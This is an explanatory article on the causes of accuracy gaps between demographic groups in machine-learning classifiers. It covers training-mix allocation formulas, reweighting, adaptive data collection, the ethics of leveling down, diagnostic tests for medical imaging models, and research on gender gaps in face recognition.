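|---|---|---|---|---|
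| A | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2% |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 31% |

The best cut-off is the same for both groups, even though B is much harder to classify and the groups are far apart, with a total variation distance of about 0.55 for each label. A model trained on enough data from A alone would find this cut-off, and adding patients from B would change nothing. B's error is noise caused by the overlap between its sick and healthy patients.

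Now suppose that B's averages are 3 and −1, so its best cut-off is 1. A model trained only on A would still put the cut-off at 0 and misclassify 16% of B's healthy patients and almost none of its sick ones. With its own cut-off, B would have the same 2% error as A, but finding that cut-off requires data from B.

We therefore can't tell from a group's difficulty whether more of its data will help. In the scaling law, a larger share of a fixed training set reduces only the σ term, which depends on the group's own examples. It doesn't change any difficulty that comes from τ or the floor δ.

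### Borrowing data from related groups

Groups that combine two attributes, such as Black women, are often small, so it matters whether related groups can stand in for them. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested this with census data from California. They trained a small neural network on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and measured its AUC on Black women. The figures are percentages, with margins of one or two points:

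| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health insurance | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, it made no clear difference whose data the network used. For the other two tasks, Black women's own data gave the best results, although on insurance the advantage over Black men's data was within the margin of error.

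Wang and colleagues then looked for the mix of Black men and white women in the training data that worked best for Black women, and replaced some of those people with Black women while keeping the total fixed. For insurance, this barely improved the results, because the network had already learned nearly everything it could about Black women from the two related groups. For commuting, the results did improve, so Black women's data contained information that was missing from both related groups' data. The measurements are somewhat noisy, but they suggest that whether a small group needs its own data can depend on the task.

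Because AUC measures only ranking, these results don't show whether a decision threshold chosen for the related groups would suit Black women. Wang and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on related groups can defeat the purpose of studying combined attributes, which is to find effects that don't appear when either attribute is studied alone. A developer needs at least enough data from the small group to test whether the substitution works.

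## What training mix should a designer choose?

The best training mix depends on whether the designer wants to minimise the average error over the population, the error of the worst-served group, or the gap between groups. These goals can require very different mixes. But average error often changes little over a wide range of mixes, so a designer can sometimes greatly reduce the worst-served group's error while raising the average only slightly.

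### Three goals

We can reuse the invented groups from the earlier worked example, with 10,000 training examples and p = 0.5. The easy group (σ² = 2, floor 2%) shares the training set with either the slow-to-learn group (σ² = 4, floor 2%) or the high-floor group (σ² = 2, floor 8%). Each group in a pair makes up half of the population.

| Hard group | Its allocation | Average error | Worst-group error | Gap |
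|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to learn | 50% | 6.24% | 7.7% | 2.8 points |
| | 61% | 6.16% | 7.1% | 1.9 points |
| | 80% | 6.47% | 6.5% | 0 |
| High floor | 50% | 7.83% | 10.8% | 6.0 points |
| | 94% | 10.06% | 10.1% | 0 |

For the slow-to-learn group, average error is lowest when that group makes up 61% of the training set. Raising its share to 80% closes the gap and increases average error by only 0.3 points. For the group with the high error floor, average error is lowest with a balanced training set, and closing the gap increases it by 2.2 points.

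In this table, the mix that closes the gap also has the lowest worst-group error, but the two goals can differ. Suppose that one group's error is 15% under any mix, because all of it is noise. Every mix that keeps the other group's error below 15% then has the same worst-group error, but among these mixes, the gap is smallest when the other group's error is highest.

### The mix with the lowest average error

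Rolf and colleagues use their scaling law to derive a general formula for the mix with the lowest average error. For the invented slow-to-learn group, the formula gives the 61% in the table. The average error is each group's error weighted by its prevalence γ_g. If the total number of examples n is fixed, the floors and the terms that depend only on n are the same for every mix. What remains to minimise is

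Σ γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−p)

where α_g is group g's allocation. At the best mix, moving a few examples from one group to another must make no difference, so an extra example has to be worth the same in every group:

p γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(p+1)) = λ

Here λ is the same number for all groups. Solving for α_g gives

α_g ∝ (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

and dividing by the sum over groups makes the shares add up to 1. For two equally prevalent groups with σ² of 4 and 2, the ratio is 2^(1/1.5) = 1.59, so the harder group should supply 1.59/2.59 = 61% of the examples. Closing the gap requires a ratio of 2^(1/p) = 4, or 80%.

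A group's share of the population affects which training mix minimizes average error, but not which mix closes the error gap. If the slow-to-learn group were only 10% of the population, average error would be lowest when that group made up 27% of the training data, but the gap would still close at 80%.

The formula also implies that a designer who cares only about average accuracy should often give small groups a larger share of the training data than their prevalence. If σ² is the same for all groups, any group that makes up no more than an equal share of the population should get at least its prevalence. With two groups, one that makes up 10% of the population should supply 19% of the examples if p = 0.5 and 25% if p = 1. The small group's errors carry little weight in the average, but its first examples reduce those errors quickly enough to justify the extra share.

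The same derivation can include costs. If an example from group g costs c_g and the budget is fixed, the number of examples from that group should be proportional to (γ_g σ_g²/c_g)^(1/(p+1)). In the 61% case, if examples from the harder group cost twice as much, the designer should buy equal numbers from both.

The formula assumes that every group has the same exponent p, but the exponents Rolf and colleagues fitted often differ between groups. It also gives a share of zero to any group with σ = 0, like the groups whose results hardly depended on allocation in the X-ray experiments. Leaving a group out is risky because the scaling law doesn't hold for very small numbers of examples, and the designer would still need test cases from that group to check the results.

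### When one mix meets two goals

In the artificial-patient experiments by Claucich and colleagues, the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. Under the scaling law with equal floors, one mix achieves both exactly when the slow-to-learn group's gap-closing allocation equals its share of the population. If that group made up 80% of the population, an 80% allocation would both close the gap and maximize overall accuracy.

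Closing the gap and minimizing average error also require nearly the same mix if the learning curves are steep. With p = 5 and equal prevalence, if the gap closes when the harder group makes up 80% of the training data, average error is lowest when that group makes up 76%. An experiment that tries mixes ten points apart could not distinguish the two. Flipped labels may produce such steep curves, because in a simple majority vote, error eventually falls faster than any power law once there are enough correct labels to outvote the wrong ones. If so, the two goals may not coincide for groups that are hard for other reasons, although the 80-20 mix in CelebA also narrowed the gap and slightly raised overall accuracy.

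### A wide range of good mixes

On the five datasets that Rolf and colleagues tested, average error changed little across the middle range of allocations, though the errors of individual groups could change considerably. The average rose sharply only near the extremes, which for the animal and vehicle photographs meant that less than 10% or more than 80% of the images were of animals.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, found a similar plateau. Each of their four groups combines a label with another attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and they score models on test data with equal numbers from each group. In a mathematical model of the task, balanced training gave 92.1% accuracy, and a tenth of the mixes they tried reached at least 91.8%. No mix can beat balanced training in that model, because the model assumes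 unlimited data and balanced training matches the test data exactly. In experiments with 343 mixes on each of four image and text datasets, some unbalanced mixes beat balanced training, though the best of 343 results will be partly due to luck.

Pan and colleagues used their model to calculate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest. The calculation needs an estimate of how easily a network can recognise the label and the other attribute. From three starting mixes, following the calculation raised accuracy faster than adding or removing the same number of examples to move towards balance. But they chose those mixes because the theory predicted an advantage there.

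They also used oversampling, which repeats existing examples, to reach the calculated mix. On artificial bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 37.6% with the original data, 36.6% after oversampling to full balance, and 54.1% after oversampling to the calculated mix. Their results for undersampling, which discards examples, are harder to use because the worst-group accuracy they report for undersampling to balance (83.7%) is higher than the average over groups (77.7%), which is impossible.

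### Changing the weights instead of the data

A designer who can't collect new data can change how much each example counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each example by γ_g/α_g, the group's prevalence divided by its allocation. If a group is 10% of the population but 1% of the training set, each of its examples counts ten times. The weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss over the population, but it depends heavily on the few people sampled from that group.

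*Group distributionally robust optimization* (GDRO) instead minimises the average training loss of the group where that loss is highest. This is equivalent to giving each group some fixed weight when the loss is convex, meaning every local minimum is global, but generally not for neural networks.

Rolf and colleagues prove that weighting examples is an imperfect substitute for a better training mix. Suppose two groups' losses vary equally from person to person, and a designer wants the groups to count equally. Weighting can achieve this with a 90-10 training set, but the estimated loss of any given model has 2.8 times the variance it would have with a 50-50 set of the same size. The estimate from 10,000 reweighted examples is therefore only as precise as one from 3,600 balanced examples. If one group's losses vary more, the most precise estimate uses more examples from that group and gives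 each of them less weight.

The experiments also showed that importance weighting and GDRO helped most when one group was very scarce, and helped less once the training mix was good. On the two image datasets, where importance weighting meant drawing scarce groups' images more often, GDRO reduced group losses more and sometimes reduced the average loss too. Importance weighting had little effect on random forests for the Adult and online-course data, and made predictions of book ratings worse.

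A third option is to add artificial examples. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, show that adding perfect artificial examples is equivalent to reweighting when data is unlimited, but can do better when data is limited. In simulations with 6,000 training examples, they shrank one group from 3,000 to 60 and then restored balance. Creating examples by interpolating between similar real ones generally narrowed the gap in true positive rates more than reweighting did, though the results became unstable when the group was smallest. This advantage may not carry over to photographs, since blending pairs of images did little for hard classes in the CIFAR experiments.

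A gap can remain even after full balancing, so Ma and colleagues also search for the amounts of artificial data, one for each combination of group and label, that minimise the gap without raising overall error by more than a set limit. With that limit at one percentage point, the search gave a smaller gap than full balancing in their simulation, with a modest loss of accuracy.

### Choosing a mix from a pilot sample

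A designer has to estimate σ and p to use the allocation formulas. Rolf and colleagues tested this approach on Goodreads reviews, using a pilot sample of 2,500 for history books and 2,500 for fantasy books. They fitted a learning curve to each genre, calculated the mix with the lowest predicted worst-group loss, and drew a new training set with that mix. They repeated the procedure ten times, for four sizes of training set.

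On average, the calculated mix had a lower worst-group loss than either a balanced mix or one that matched the genres' prevalence, and it did not increase the average loss. But the recommendations varied enormously between pilot samples:

| Size of new training set | Recommended share for one genre |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% |

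At 40,000 reviews, the lowest recommendation is less than one review. The range widens because the fitted curves are extrapolated further beyond the pilot data, where small differences in the fit matter more. Rolf and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as one signal among many. It would be safer to collect the new data in stages and refit the curves after each stage, so that each forecast stays close to the existing data.

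### Collecting from the worst-served group

Adaptive collection avoids forecasting altogether. In the method of Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, the designer measures each group's loss on a separate comparison set, draws a new example from the group with the highest loss, updates the model and repeats. For convex losses they prove that, after T steps,

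expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest achievable + WL/√T + 2R

The constant W describes the range of allowed models, and L describes how steeply the loss can change. R is the largest likely error in measuring a group's loss on the comparison set. More steps shrink the middle term but not R, which depends on the group with the fewest comparison examples. A designer with only a few dozen comparison examples of a group may therefore keep collecting data from the wrong group.

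The method in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (Shekhar, Fields and colleagues, 2021) draws examples from the group whose loss could plausibly be highest, allowing for the uncertainty that comes from having few examples. It also keeps any group from having far fewer examples than the others. It uses half of the examples for training and half for measuring the losses.

In one example, two artificial groups have ideal decision boundaries at right angles to each other. The centres of the two classes are twice as far apart in one group as in the other, which makes that group easier to classify. Worst-group accuracy was highest when the easier group supplied about 23% of the training data.

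Shekhar and colleagues also prove that the mix with the lowest worst-group loss gives every group the same loss if two conditions hold. The first is that giving a group more weight always lowers its loss. The second is that the best model for any group does better on that group than on every other. The second condition can fail when one group is much easier, because even a model trained only on the hard group may do better on the easy one. If it does, no mix equalises the losses, and a method that always draws from the worst-served group will never switch to the easy one.

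Minimising worst-group error has a serious weakness when the hard group's error is irreducible, because it justifies any loss to the easy group as long as the hard group gains something. In the worked example, raising the hard group's share of the training set from 50% to 94% barely reduces that group's error but more than doubles the easy group's. If the designer adds new examples instead of replacing existing ones, the easy group may lose less, but most of the collection budget is still wasted.

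Abernethy and colleagues suggest mixing examples from the whole population into those drawn for each group. With a 30% blend, three in ten of the examples drawn for the hard group come from the whole population, so the model keeps learning about everyone. The designer chooses the percentage and so decides how much average accuracy to give up for the worst-served group.

### Leveling down

Some methods narrow the error gap between groups without improving accuracy for any group. Zietlow and colleagues tested the penalty described earlier and other published fairness methods on CelebA, including oversampling and training on artificial images. Averaged over 13 labels, every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for both men and women.

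One explanation is that large networks make almost no errors on their training images, so requiring equal error rates across groups on those images leaves almost nothing to correct. This requirement can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network less accurate overall. Earlier methods designed for simple models can work as intended because those models make many errors on their training data.

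Zietlow and colleagues instead used an image generator to create new faces that blend features of similar ones. In an adaptive version, they created images for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. These results are averages over 32 labels:

| Groups and training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
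| Men and women; 10,000 | Ordinary training | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| | Adaptive images | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four combinations of sex and label; 160,000 | Ordinary training | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| | Adaptive images | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, overall and worst-group accuracy rose slightly, but the gap between groups widened. A designer who judged models by the gap would therefore have rejected one that was more accurate for the worst-served group. With four groups, worst-group accuracy rose by more than six points, but overall accuracy fell. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by worst-group error and collecting more data from the worst-served group.

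Whether leveling down is ever acceptable is an ethical question. Abernethy and colleagues point out that lower accuracy can deprive people of access to services. Claucich and colleagues argue that in health care, deliberately worsening results for some patients may violate the principle of non-maleficence, or doing no harm. But egalitarian philosophers such as Larry Temkin hold that equality can be valuable in itself, so leveling down may be better in one respect even if it is worse overall. Relative accuracy can also matter in practice, because if two groups compete for the same jobs, the group with more accurate assessments may have an advantage that harms the other group.

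A strict ban on making any group worse off would rule out leveling down, but also changes that help one group while harming another. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a short proof that if a model has the lowest possible average error, any model with different group errors must be worse for at least one group, since otherwise its average error would be even lower. In the worked example, moving from 61% to 80% lowers the slow-to-learn group's error by 0.6 points and raises the easy group's by 1.3. I think such a transfer is easier to defend than a change that helps nobody. Some changes can still help every group, because real models are rarely the best possible and new measurements can make better models available.

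A designer can also set a minimum standard for every group, which Rystrøm and colleagues consider often more appropriate in medicine. If the standard were an error of at most 7.5%, any mix with roughly 53% to 86% of examples from the slow-to-learn group would meet it, and the designer could choose the 61% mix, which has the lowest average error. No mix of 10,000 examples would meet that standard for the group with the high error floor. The designer would then need better measurements or a different model, or should not use the classifier for that group.

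### What collection costs a minority

Over-representing a small group can place a heavy burden on its members. Suppose the slow-to-learn group makes up 1% of a city of a million people, and a designer wants 10,000 training examples from different residents. Minimising average error would require data from about 690 of the group's 10,000 members. Closing the error gap would require data from 8,000 of them and 2,000 of the other 990,000 residents.

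Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can subject a group to undue surveillance or take place without its consent. It may also fail to help if the group's labels are systematically wrong or the recorded variables suit the majority better. If the recommended share for a group is far above its prevalence, they suggest asking why the model needs so much of that group's data.

Alloula and colleagues hope that predicting which groups will benefit can prevent unnecessary data collection from the others. They recommend reporting the uncertainty in these predictions and checking them with domain experts, because small samples and wrong group labels can make the predictions misleading.

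## How can one tell which factor is behind a gap in a real system?

The most direct test is to retrain the model on equal numbers of examples from each group. If the gap closes, the smaller group probably had too few examples. If it stays open, the cause could be harder cases, a different mix of cases, wrong labels or an unrecorded subgroup, and each of these needs its own test. All the tests can mislead, often because a shortage of data looks like difficulty. Researchers have run many of them on face recognition and have explained only part of the gap between men and women.

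### An invented diagnosis

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease from scans, using 9,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B. It then tests the model on new patients, 2,000 from A and 200 from B. The model misclassifies 7% of the test patients from A and 15% of those from B.

The 8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 patients in B, so even a million test patients from A would barely reduce it. Published gaps can be just as uncertain. The 8.5-point gap between men and women that Chen and colleagues found in the Adult data has a margin of 6.9 points.

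The hospital runs four tests and gets these results:

| Test | Error on A | Error on B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | 7% | 15% | 8 points |
| Retraining on 1,000 patients from each group | 11% | 15% | 4 points |
| A separate model for each group, 1,000 patients each | 12% | 16% | 4 points |
| Learning curves extended to unlimited data | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Model in use, with A reweighted to B's mix of cases | 11% | 15% | 4 points |

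Taken at face value, these results suggest that half of the gap comes from B's scarcity and half from B's mix of cases. Results from a real system would rarely agree this well.

### Retraining on equal numbers

Balanced retraining isolates the effect of one group having fewer examples. Here it halves the gap, but only by making the model worse for group A, so the hospital should use the retrained model to investigate the cause of the gap and not deploy it.

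The remaining 4-point gap doesn't prove that B's cases are intrinsically harder. If the classifier needs more data to learn B's cases, a gap at 1,000 patients each might disappear at 100,000 each. Discarding 8,000 patients from A can also raise the error on B, if their data was helping the classifier learn B's cases. And with only 200 test patients from B, the margin of error is 5 points, so the true gap after balancing could be zero.

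Cross-validation would cut the margin of error on B's error rate from about 5 points to 2, because all 1,200 patients from B would contribute to the estimate. The hospital would pool its training and test patients, train on most of them, test on the rest, and repeat this until every patient had been tested once. It should also repeat the retraining with different random selections from A, because one selection could be unusual.

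Training a separate model on each group isolates the effect of sharing a model. The gap is 4 points whether the models are separate or shared, so competition between the groups probably isn't the cause. Each group's error is a point higher with separate models because each model learns from fewer patients. The comparison is valid only because each group supplies 1,000 patients in both cases.

### Extending the learning curves

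Learning curves can separate error that more data would remove from error that would remain. The hospital retrains the model with 250, 500 and 1,000 patients from B and measures errors of 21%, 17.5% and 15%. Two very different curves fit these results:

| Patients from B | Curve with a 9% floor | Curve with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 500 | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
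| 2,000 | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| 9,000 | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Unlimited | 9.0% | 0% |

The first curve has an exponent of 0.5 and a high error floor for B, while the second has an exponent of 0.24 and no floor. Over the measured range they differ by less than 0.3 points, which is far too little to detect with 200 test patients.

Both curves predict an error of about 13% with 2,000 patients, so the hospital can be fairly confident that doubling B's data would help, even though it can't tell how much error would eventually remain.

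### Bounding the irreducible error

A nearest-neighbour estimate puts limits on noise. For each patient, the hospital finds the most similar other patient and predicts the same diagnosis. If patients with a given scan have the disease with probability c, their noise e is the smaller of c and 1 − c. Two such patients have different diagnoses with probability 2e(1 − e), which is never less than e or more than 2e. If the nearest-neighbour method has an average error of E, then

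(1 − √(1 − 2E))/2 ≤ noise ≤ E

Suppose the nearest-neighbor error E is 12% for group A and 24% for group B. The bounds on irreducible error are then 6% to 12% for A and 14% to 24% for B, so B seems to have more noise. The 14% lower bound also seems to imply that almost all of the classifier's 15% error on B is irreducible, which contradicts the learning curves.

The formula assumes that each patient's nearest neighbour is practically identical. B has fewer patients, so its neighbours are less similar, and the noise estimate for B includes some of the effect of its small sample. Using the same number of patients from each group would make the comparison fairer, though both estimates could still be too high. Chen and colleagues note that no method of estimating noise is guaranteed to converge on the right answer without assumptions about the data.

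### Matching the mix of cases

The hospital's patients have either early or advanced disease signs on their scans, and early signs are harder to classify:

| Group | Share with early signs | Error, early signs | Error, advanced signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 24% | 4% |
| B | 35% | 28% | 8% |

If A had B's mix, its error would be 0.35 × 24% + 0.65 × 4% = 11%. The difference in mix therefore accounts for 4 of the 8 points, and the other 4 arise because the model does worse on B within each type. Matching also splits small groups into smaller ones. B has only 70 test patients with early signs, so their 28% error rate has a margin of error of more than 10 points.

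Pfohl and colleagues developed a general version of this comparison. They reweight the whole population to match a group's distribution of some control variable, then compare the error on the reweighted population with the group's error. The control variable can be the model's inputs, the true label or the model's score. Choosing the wrong one can make a model look unfair when it is already the best possible for every group.

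For example, suppose the recorded inputs put each patient at either 5% or 60% risk of a disease, and these risks are correct in both groups. High-risk patients make up 10% of A and 50% of B. The best model predicts disease only for high-risk patients. It is wrong for 5% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk ones, so its error rate is 8.5% for A and 22.5% for B. Neither more training examples nor a separate model for B could lower either figure.

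Matching the groups on their inputs removes this 14-point gap, but matching them on the label removes only part of it. The disease affects 10.5% of A and 32.5% of B, and reweighting A to have B's disease rate raises A's error only to 16.9%. The remaining 5.6 points arise because risk profiles differ between the groups even among sick patients and among healthy ones, not because the classifier treats B poorly.

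For a model that doesn't receive group membership, the right variable depends on how the groups differ:

| Difference between the groups | Variable that explains the gap |
|---|---|
| Different mix of inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk | Inputs |
| Different disease rates, but the disease looks the same | True label |
| The same inputs carry different risks for other reasons | Neither |

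In the last case, matching on the score can explain the gap if the model uses group membership and is optimal for each group.

Matching patients across groups can hide the effect of under-representation, even when they are matched on the right variable. Suppose the hospital matched patients on their entire scans. A model without access to group membership gives identical scans the same prediction, so if patients with identical scans also have the same risk, the matched patients have the same expected error. The whole 8-point gap would vanish from the comparison, including the 4 points that more data from B could remove. Pfohl and colleagues warn that this comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from an unavoidable difference in cases.

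Pfohl and colleagues also tested the method on US census data. Differences in inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance. In the income task, a given score also meant a different chance of high income for people recorded as "Other" than for everyone else. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs didn't fix this, but training separate models did. They suggest that under-representation of the "Other" group may have been the cause.

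### How class prevalence changes accuracy

The proportion of cases with a disease can change accuracy even if the model detects the disease equally well in every group. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. If π is the proportion who are sick, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 94%. At those rates, its accuracy would be 90% in a group where 8% have the condition and 65% in a group where 61% do.

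Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately avoids this problem, but both still depend on the mix of cases. In the example with two risk levels, the best possible model detects 57% of sick patients in A and 92% in B.

### Wrong labels

If a model is trained on wrong labels, the error gap depends on whether the model can distinguish the affected group from others. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied the case where some sick patients in one group are labelled healthy.

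Suppose this happens to a quarter of the sick patients in B, and B makes up 20% of patients with any given type of scan. If the model can identify B from the image, it learns to estimate B's risk at 0.75 times the true risk. It then predicts "healthy" for anyone in B whose true risk is below 67%, instead of the correct 50%. If it can't identify B, it learns 0.95 times the true risk for both groups, which makes the effective cut-off 53%. The label errors then harm B less, but they shift the cut-off for A by the same amount, so comparing the groups may not reveal the problem.

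Jones and colleagues tested this on five medical image datasets by relabelling 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. They measured how separable the groups were by training networks to recognise them and calculating the AUC, which ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. As the AUC rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

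This kind of separability measures how well groups can be told apart from the images, whereas latent separation measures how well they can be told apart from a disease model's representations. A patient's sex can be predicted almost perfectly from a chest X-ray. Models trained on the altered labels used this information, but models trained on the original labels did not seem to.

None of the hospital's tests would reliably detect wrong labels if the test set had the same errors, because predictions that repeated those errors would be scored as correct. The hospital would need independent experts to recheck a random sample from each group, including patients recorded as healthy.

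### Hidden subgroups

A gap between recorded groups may come from a smaller group that nobody recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such groups by clustering images, using visual features from a general-purpose image model together with the predictions of the classifier under test.

As a check, they added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in sick patients. Without information about where the marks were, the method found groups on which the classifier's accuracy matched its accuracy on the true combinations of marks. In unaltered X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, which comparisons by recorded attributes had missed. In a skin-lesion dataset, it found a group of 738 images, 17 of them malignant, on which the classifier was 5%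 accurate. Most of these errors must have been false alarms, since at most 17 could have been missed cancers.

In the 2026 study, the heart-enlargement model's accuracy on 22,281 test images ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded ones. Class prevalence could explain much of the wider range, since it varied from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups. But sensitivity also varied, from 10% to 98%. In a group associated with men with a high body mass index, the model was 89% accurate but detected only a tenth of the enlarged hearts.

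Some of these gaps come from the search method. The least accurate group consisted largely of patients whom the classifier had flagged as sick, and the classifier's sensitivity in that group was 98% and its specificity 2%. Any group selected for positive predictions will show high sensitivity and low specificity, however good the classifier is. This was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

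Groups are more informative when their members share a visible feature. One of the worst-served groups contained many patients with pacemakers, and retraining the model to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 labelled images, that gain could be due to chance. The discovered groups were generally more strongly linked to how the X-ray was taken than to sex or ethnicity, and several had no clear explanation.

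If the hospital found a hidden group, it would have reason to repeat the earlier tests on that group. For instance, if pacemakers were more common in B, the gap might come from having too few pacemaker images rather than too few patients from B.

### Face recognition after balanced training

A face recognition system scores the similarity of two photographs and, if the score is above a threshold, treats them as showing the same person. It can wrongly accept photographs of two different people (a false match) or wrongly reject two photographs of one person (a false non-match). Studies have generally found that women have higher rates of both errors than men.

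Under-representation is an obvious possible cause of a gap, and training on balanced data can test it. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports that the training data for ArcFace, a widely used system, were only about 27% female. But when the researchers trained two networks on equal numbers of men and women, both still separated women's faces less well than men's.

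Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, followed this with 42 training runs, using two datasets, three training methods and seven selections of men and women. Men had higher accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons after balanced training. These are the results of the best combination of dataset and method on mugshots of white people, with the total number of training images fixed:

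| Women's share of training data | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Gap (men minus women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 points |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 points |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 points |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 points |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 points |

Accuracy here is the share of same-person pairs the system accepts when its threshold lets through one in 100,000 pairs of different people. Scarcity clearly matters, since women's accuracy rises by 2.5 points as their share of the training set goes from zero to half, but it hardly improves beyond that. The gap is smaller at 75% women than at 50% mainly because men do worse. The paper's abstract states that a mostly male training set minimises the gap, but for this combination its results show the opposite on all four test sets.

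The same experiments let us compare joint and separate training. A network trained on 22,499 women alone was 97.71% accurate on women. Adding an equal number of men raised that to 99.09%. The gap between the sexes was 1.79 points with separate networks and 0.56 with the shared one, an amplification factor of about 0.3. The shared network also trained for twice as many steps, which may account for some of the improvement. Still, there is no sign here that sharing a model with men lowered accuracy for women.

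Balancing a face recognition training set by race did not equalise accuracy across races. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), a training set with 25% of its faces from each of four racial groups produced a larger spread in accuracy than one with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three groups.

The same kind of test can point clearly to the training mix in a different system. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) varied the proportions of male and female speech used to train detectors of fake audio. For 31 of 32 types of fake, the detectors performed better on whichever sex dominated the training data.

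### Skin, face shape and hair

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews tests of several other explanations. One test found no clear evidence that darker skin causes false matches. Among African-American men, the pairs most likely to cause false matches had about the same skin tones as typical pairs of different people. Matching women and men on variation in face height, or on the ratio of width to height, did not noticeably reduce the gap between the sexes.

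Matching images of women and men by how much of the face was visible had a much larger effect. Women's hair more often covers part of the face, which leaves less for the system to compare. In the matched images of white and African-American people, women's false non-match rate was the same as men's or slightly lower, but their false match rate was still higher.

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, also accounted for beards and baldness. Two men look less alike if only one has a beard, which makes false matches between men rarer. The researchers removed images of bald or bearded people and paired the remaining men and women by the area their hair covered. The table gives the distance between women's and men's score distributions, in standard deviations, before and after matching:

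| Mugshots and system | Pairs of different people | Pairs of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| African-American, ArcFace | 0.51 → 0.13 | 0.28 → 0.00 |
| African-American, balanced training | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.38 → 0.04 |
| White, ArcFace | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.21 → 0.00 |
| White, balanced training | 0.29 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.03 |

Matching left only 2,127 images of each sex for African-Americans and 684 for white people, so Bhatta and colleagues also drew 1,000 random samples of the same sizes. With ArcFace, the random African-American samples had an average distance of 0.50 for pairs of different people, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so chance can't explain the fall to 0.13. The evidence for white people is weaker because, for pairs of the same person, the random distances varied so much that a value near zero was only 1.6 standard deviations from their average.

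These results show that hairstyle is a large part of what makes women's photographs harder for these systems. The error isn't necessarily irreducible, since training on more varied hairstyles might reduce it. The matched images also exclude most of the men, because the researchers' software detected facial hair in 90% of the African-American men's images and 70% of the white men's. Women using a real system would still face the original gap.

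Adjusting the threshold is one possible remedy. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, set it according to how similar the facial hair was in the two photographs. This reduced the ratio of the highest to the lowest false match rate across facial-hair categories from 10.7 to 1.8 among African-Americans and from 25.9 to 1.3 among white people.

Wu and Bowyer (2023) found in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that test sets described as balanced were not balanced on factors known to affect accuracy. Even when a test set has equal numbers of people and images from each group, one group's photographs can still be harder to classify.

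### What researchers still can't explain

The 2023 review found no complete explanation for differences by race and sex. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology have done much of the work on hair and face shape, often using the same collection of mugshots. Their results may not carry over to everyday photographs, where lighting, pose and make-up vary more.

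Newer work still starts from balanced data. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) trains on 1.3 million images balanced across four ethnic groups and adds another method to reduce bias. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports an accuracy disparity of 0.043 for a model trained on demographically balanced artificial faces, compared with 0.068 and 0.087 for two alternatives. The model was less accurate overall, and the datasets differ in more than balance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

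The US standards institute NIST tracks error gaps in the face recognition systems submitted to it. For each system, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets a single threshold that gives three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then lists the best and worst error rates across regions, ages and sexes. These figures can show a large gap, but finding its cause would require controlled changes to the training data or the test photographs.
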